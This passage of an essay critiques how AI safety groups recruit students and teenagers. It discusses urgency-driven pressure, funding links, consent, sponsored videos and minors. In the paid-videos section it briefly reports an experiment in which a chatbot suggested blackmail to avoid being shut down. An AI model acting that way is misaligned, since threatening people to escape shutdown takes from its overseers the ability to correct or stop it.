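Some students then go to a retreat or workshop. Kairos runs workshops for about 30 people, and ML4Good (2026) residential bootcamps for about 20. The next step is longer training, such as Kairos's SPAR research programme or the MATS fellowship, which provides free housing and a $19,200 stipend. Neither BlueDot's *About us* page nor MATS's application page gives a minimum age. Campaign groups such as PauseAI ask for much less at first, since a recruit can start by joining a march.

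### What a warning does in a pitch

Suppose a recruiter tells a student that AI may kill all eight billion people, and that joining the field would give her a one in a billion chance of preventing it. On average that would save eight lives, which seems to outweigh almost anything else she could do in her twenties. But nobody can tell a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion, and at one in a trillion the average falls to less than a hundredth of a life. Philosophers call this kind of trap Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed robber who promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth handing over a wallet. The student would do better to ask what people with her skills have achieved in the field so far.

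Short AI timelines make waiting seem foolish. Kairos used to estimate that the best people in its programmes took one to three years to start having an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. It attributes this mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, and adds in a footnote that more people are making "highly risky" moves, such as dropping out of university. Kairos treats the faster pace as a reason to support more young people, but deciding faster doesn't necessarily mean deciding well.

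A warning also makes it harder to say no. A student who thinks lives depend on her answer may feel she is letting people die by refusing, a guilt few people feel about turning down the rowing club. Recruiters can feel this pressure too. James, who worked for the Global Challenges Project, a series of student workshops, recalls being so fervent at first that disagreement confused and disheartened him.

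### Complaints from inside the movement

James was replying to Hawking (2022), who warned in *Bad omens in current community building* that effective altruism groups were driving good people away by trying too hard to convert them. In 2022 many students first heard about AI risk in these groups, which usually began by discussing how to do the most good with one's money or career. Some organisers read newcomers a prepared script or recorded details of private conversations without asking. One admitted that if a series of moves could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play them.

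Hawking imagines two newcomers. Alice disputes some of the assumptions in the first session. The facilitators thank her but don't really answer her, and she is unimpressed. Bob has been feeling aimless, would like someone to tell him what to do, and is delighted. An organiser who counts committed members will spend more time on Bob, so over the years the movement will lose the people most likely to notice its mistakes.

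James agreed with all of Hawking's specific advice but blamed overwork more than targets. He wrote that student organisers have a few hours a week and that it's easier to talk to people who already agree. He advised them to give people a chance to hear the ideas, accept that some won't be persuaded, and be patient, because organisers in a hurry try to persuade people instead of explaining. Patience is hard for anyone who expects AI to kill everyone within a few years. Kairos now runs the workshops James worked for, and considers them the best way it knows to move people who have already heard of AI safety into full-time work.

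Scripts and contact lists are normal in community organising, as another reader pointed out, but a union organiser's script is usually about the listener's own wages, which the listener can judge. A first-year student can't easily judge an argument about superintelligence.

A former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group has described flying to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat three months after getting involved, hearing almost everyone call AI safety the most important cause, and going home convinced. Months later, after reading critics of the movement, the student concluded, "I got duped." The student argued that retreats leave no time to look up counterarguments and make newcomers reluctant to disagree with their hosts.

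As an organiser, the same student had asked five people at the end of a reading course to name the world's most pressing problem. Two said AI safety, although neither had a background in AI. The student urged those two to apply for conferences and workshops but did not follow up with the other three. The writer concedes that organisers may have less influence than this suggests, since people who stay may have held similar views already. But even if nobody changed their mind, the other three got less attention because they did not name AI safety.

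One sympathetic reply said such groups struggle to stay open-minded because someone who thinks the world is about to end sees a person who disagrees as at best useless and at worst harmful. The reply suggested that AI safety should become a separate movement, and this has partly happened. The Centre for Effective Altruism ended its programme for organisers at selected universities and later spun off its support for AI safety groups. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy passed its funding for AI safety organisers to Kairos.

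These changes may have had other causes, but they deal with some of the complaints. A student who joins an AI safety group today knows what it is about, whereas a student in 2022 could join a club about charity that then steered them towards AI. The Columbia organiser thought student leaders received far too much money. Kairos's Pathfinder fellowship pays for a group's expenses and offers stipends only to graduate students. Kairos is also building a shared database of people who have taken part in AI safety programmes. It promises to ask for their consent first and to let them see their records or leave the database, which is much better than keeping secret notes.

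Some groups still introduce the worst forecasts gradually. In *AI safety university organizing*, a guide based on the views of organisers of 13 groups, one group recalls that it didn't emphasise catastrophe at first and let it emerge from the readings. A physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research found the subject much bigger than she expected. Starting gently is good teaching, but the advertisement should mention extinction, because some people have good reasons to avoid the subject for now.

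### The case for recruiting students

If the forecasters are right, somebody has to work on the problem, and the people who could do it need to hear about it. Students are adults who are free to join an army or work for a company that builds AI. Those companies can recruit on the same campuses with far higher salaries, so students would have a less balanced choice if safety groups stayed quiet.

Many applicants are also alarmed before any recruiter reaches them. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos reports that many people across its programmes say events such as the Hugging Face attack prompted their interest. Offering them something to do is kinder than leaving them to read frightening posts alone. Meaningful work may relieve their fear, but thinking about extinction every day at work could make it worse. Recruiters could find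 out by asking members about their anxiety and sleep when they join and again a year later. They would need to include people who left, and Hawking suggests offering pizza to those who drop out of a course in exchange for their opinions.

The claim that the field needs every student it can get is the weakest part of the case. *Help us find and support the world's most talented* (2026), by Kairos, Non-Trivial and Leaf, covers two organisations that teach teenagers and reports that programmes turn most applicants away.

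| Programme in 2026 | Applicants | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR, latest round | 6,000 | Well over 500 expected |
| Non-Trivial, research course | 3,823 | 532 (13.9%) |
| Leaf, winter courses | 3,901 | 11.2% |
| Leaf, summer courses | 3,580 | 13.5% |

Jobs are scarcer than the advertised success rates suggest. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, but it selected them from a larger pool. If SPAR accepted 500 of its 6,000 applicants and they did just as well, about 375, or 6% of all applicants, would reach a job that way. The real figure is probably lower because SPAR takes less experienced people, although some of those it rejects will find another way in. Kairos has identified around 80 people who took part in its programmes and went on to full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations, which it calls a conservative count.

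The field may still be short of certain kinds of people. Kairos thinks it needs generalists, who can run projects and organisations, more than it needs researchers. Explaining this to a physics student is more honest and useful than telling her that the world needs her.

### What recruits should know before they agree

Medical researchers also ask people to take risks for the benefit of others. The Belmont Report, which a US government commission published in 1979, bases consent on information, comprehension and voluntariness. American rules require researchers to give volunteers enough time to decide and to let them leave whenever they want without penalty.

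Recruiters for dangerous humanitarian and political work have followed similar principles. Médecins Sans Frontières, which sends doctors into war zones, states in its charter that members understand the risks of their missions. In June 1964, civil rights organisers were training students in Ohio to register Black voters in Mississippi when three of their colleagues disappeared there. Robert Moses, who directed the project, told the trainees that the men were probably dead and that anyone could go home. Most still went to Mississippi, so his warning did not ruin the project.

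The comparison with research is imperfect, because somebody who refuses a drug trial avoids its risks, whereas a student who refuses to work on AI safety still faces the risks from AI. A recruiter shouldn't exploit this by implying that joining will make the student safer, since her own risk will be almost the same either way.

Recruits should know how many applicants get in and how many of those, counting the ones who drop out, find paid work. A 2025 survey by MATS can't supply these figures, because its 123 respondents chose to take part and were mostly engaged or successful alumni. Chin and Rodskog mention in a footnote that founding a group is scary and takes a huge amount of time. They should tell candidates this in the first call.

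Coefficient Giving funds Kairos, which funds student groups, and *AI safety funder bulletin* also lists it as a donor to BlueDot. A student who hears the same view of AI from her university group, an online course and a workshop may think that three independent organisations agree, when one fund has paid for all three. Each organisation may have reached the view honestly, but she should know about the connection.

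A course should include the best critics of its forecasts, and organisers should answer objections or admit that they can't. Leaving a group is harder when all your friends are in it, so members who change their minds should still be invited to the parties.

Nobody should agree to leave university, change jobs or give away savings during a retreat. A fair rule is to wait two weeks at home and talk to someone outside the movement before deciding. If a job has a real deadline, the recruiter should mention it before the retreat begins.

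### One pitch, rewritten

The *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* page from CAISH, Cambridge's student AI safety hub, opens with "Transformative AI is coming. What will you do?" Below this, the organisers write more cautiously, citing AI's results in coding, mathematics and science and saying that if progress continues, AI "could" become the most transformative technology in history. The heading leaves out that condition and asks readers how they will respond, as if they already agreed. The organisers add that the world needs "talented, driven individuals", which is flattering and makes readers who aren't interested feel that they lack drive.

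An imaginary student group could write this instead:

"Could AI become a threat to everyone? Some researchers think so, and others think it's very unlikely. In one survey, about half of those who replied put the chance of extinction, or of humans permanently losing power over their future, at 10% or more. A quarter put it at 1% or less. We'll read both sides for two hours a week over six weeks, and someone who thinks we're wrong will lead one session."

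"You don't have to agree with us or want a career in this. Those careers are competitive, and training programmes reject most applicants. Kairos pays for our room and pizza with money from Coefficient Giving, which wants more people to work on AI safety. You can stop coming whenever you like, and we won't keep notes on you without asking. We run the course every term, so you can take it later if this is a bad time to read about extinction."

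Fewer people may apply, but Alice is more likely to be among them. If the poster has room for only one line, the group could print "Could AI threaten everyone? Six weeks, both sides."

### Paid videos

Campaigners have begun to reach young people through online creators they already watch. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow sponsored by ControlAI got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another campaigning nonprofit, has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supports creators for eight weeks and requires 60% of their content to be about AI's effects on society, which can include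 jobs as well as catastrophe.

Creators compete for attention, which rewards the most frightening version of a story. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", then reached 10 million views. He had found a basis for the word in Anthropic's paper, but people who saw only the title may have thought an AI had killed someone. "AI chose murder in a simulated test" would have been almost as striking and much harder to misread.

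*Videos covering AI news and politics*, a creator's funding request, proposes to increase how many times a day people are "confronted with this issue". That would help a campaign for a law but be bad for viewers who already can't stop thinking about it. Readers of *RA x ControlAI video*, a post about a film the channel Rational Animations made with ControlAI, discussed whether the film should have ended with general advice instead of a call to join the sponsor. Naming the sponsor at the start would let viewers judge that request.

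Campaigners can sponsor creators without requiring them to agree. Hank Green, whose science show ControlAI sponsored, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us", and he has also interviewed critics of the industry. Campaigners could make this normal by stating in the contract that the creator is free to disagree. If many of a creator's viewers are children, campaigners should choose someone else.

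### Recruits under 18

Some organisations recruit teenagers directly. Leaf (2026) offers online courses to 15- to 19-year-olds, including one on AI, and Non-Trivial takes people aged 14 to 20 who haven't started university. Leaf graduated 684 students and Non-Trivial 125 from their main programmes this year, and they plan to reach 1,600 next year. Carina Initiatives is their main funder, and some parents pay fees to Leaf.

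Extinction forecasts are unusual on a school careers page. An earlier advertisement, Leaf's *Dilemmas and dangers in AI*, promised to "boost your UCAS/CV!" (UCAS handles British university applications). It offered talks on existential risks from AI, help with Oxford and Cambridge interviews, and up to £1,000 for follow-up projects. A 16-year-old who wants a place at Oxford might sit through frightening material because she thinks her application depends on it. The course followed a unit called "Could AI wipe out humanity?" with one on where the experts stand, which is a good way to handle the subject.

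Non-Trivial and Leaf also direct teenagers to other organisations. They report more than 1,500 targeted referrals of alumni this year, and invite employers and programmes to use their records of former students. A question on their application forms has brought six other organisations over 15,000 newsletter subscriptions. Non-Trivial told job applicants that it wants to build a community to work on existential risks such as advanced AI, and parents should read that same statement before they give permission.

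Non-Trivial reports that nobody reported harm from its research course on its feedback forms. That is reassuring, but only 417 of the 532 people it accepted finished, and a frightened 15-year-old may stop logging in without filling out a form. Non-Trivial could learn more by sending a short message to each person who leaves.

American research rules normally require a parent's permission and the child's agreement. The Mississippi organisers wanted parents' permission for volunteers under 21. Recruiters should ask for both the parent's permission and the student's agreement, and show parents the reading list. They should wait until a student is 18 before sending newsletters or making referrals, keep under-18s away from retreats about extinction, and never tell a child that the world needs them to act. A student who finishes the course thinking the danger is exaggerated should get the same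 certificate and the same help with university applications as one who wants to spend her life preventing it.
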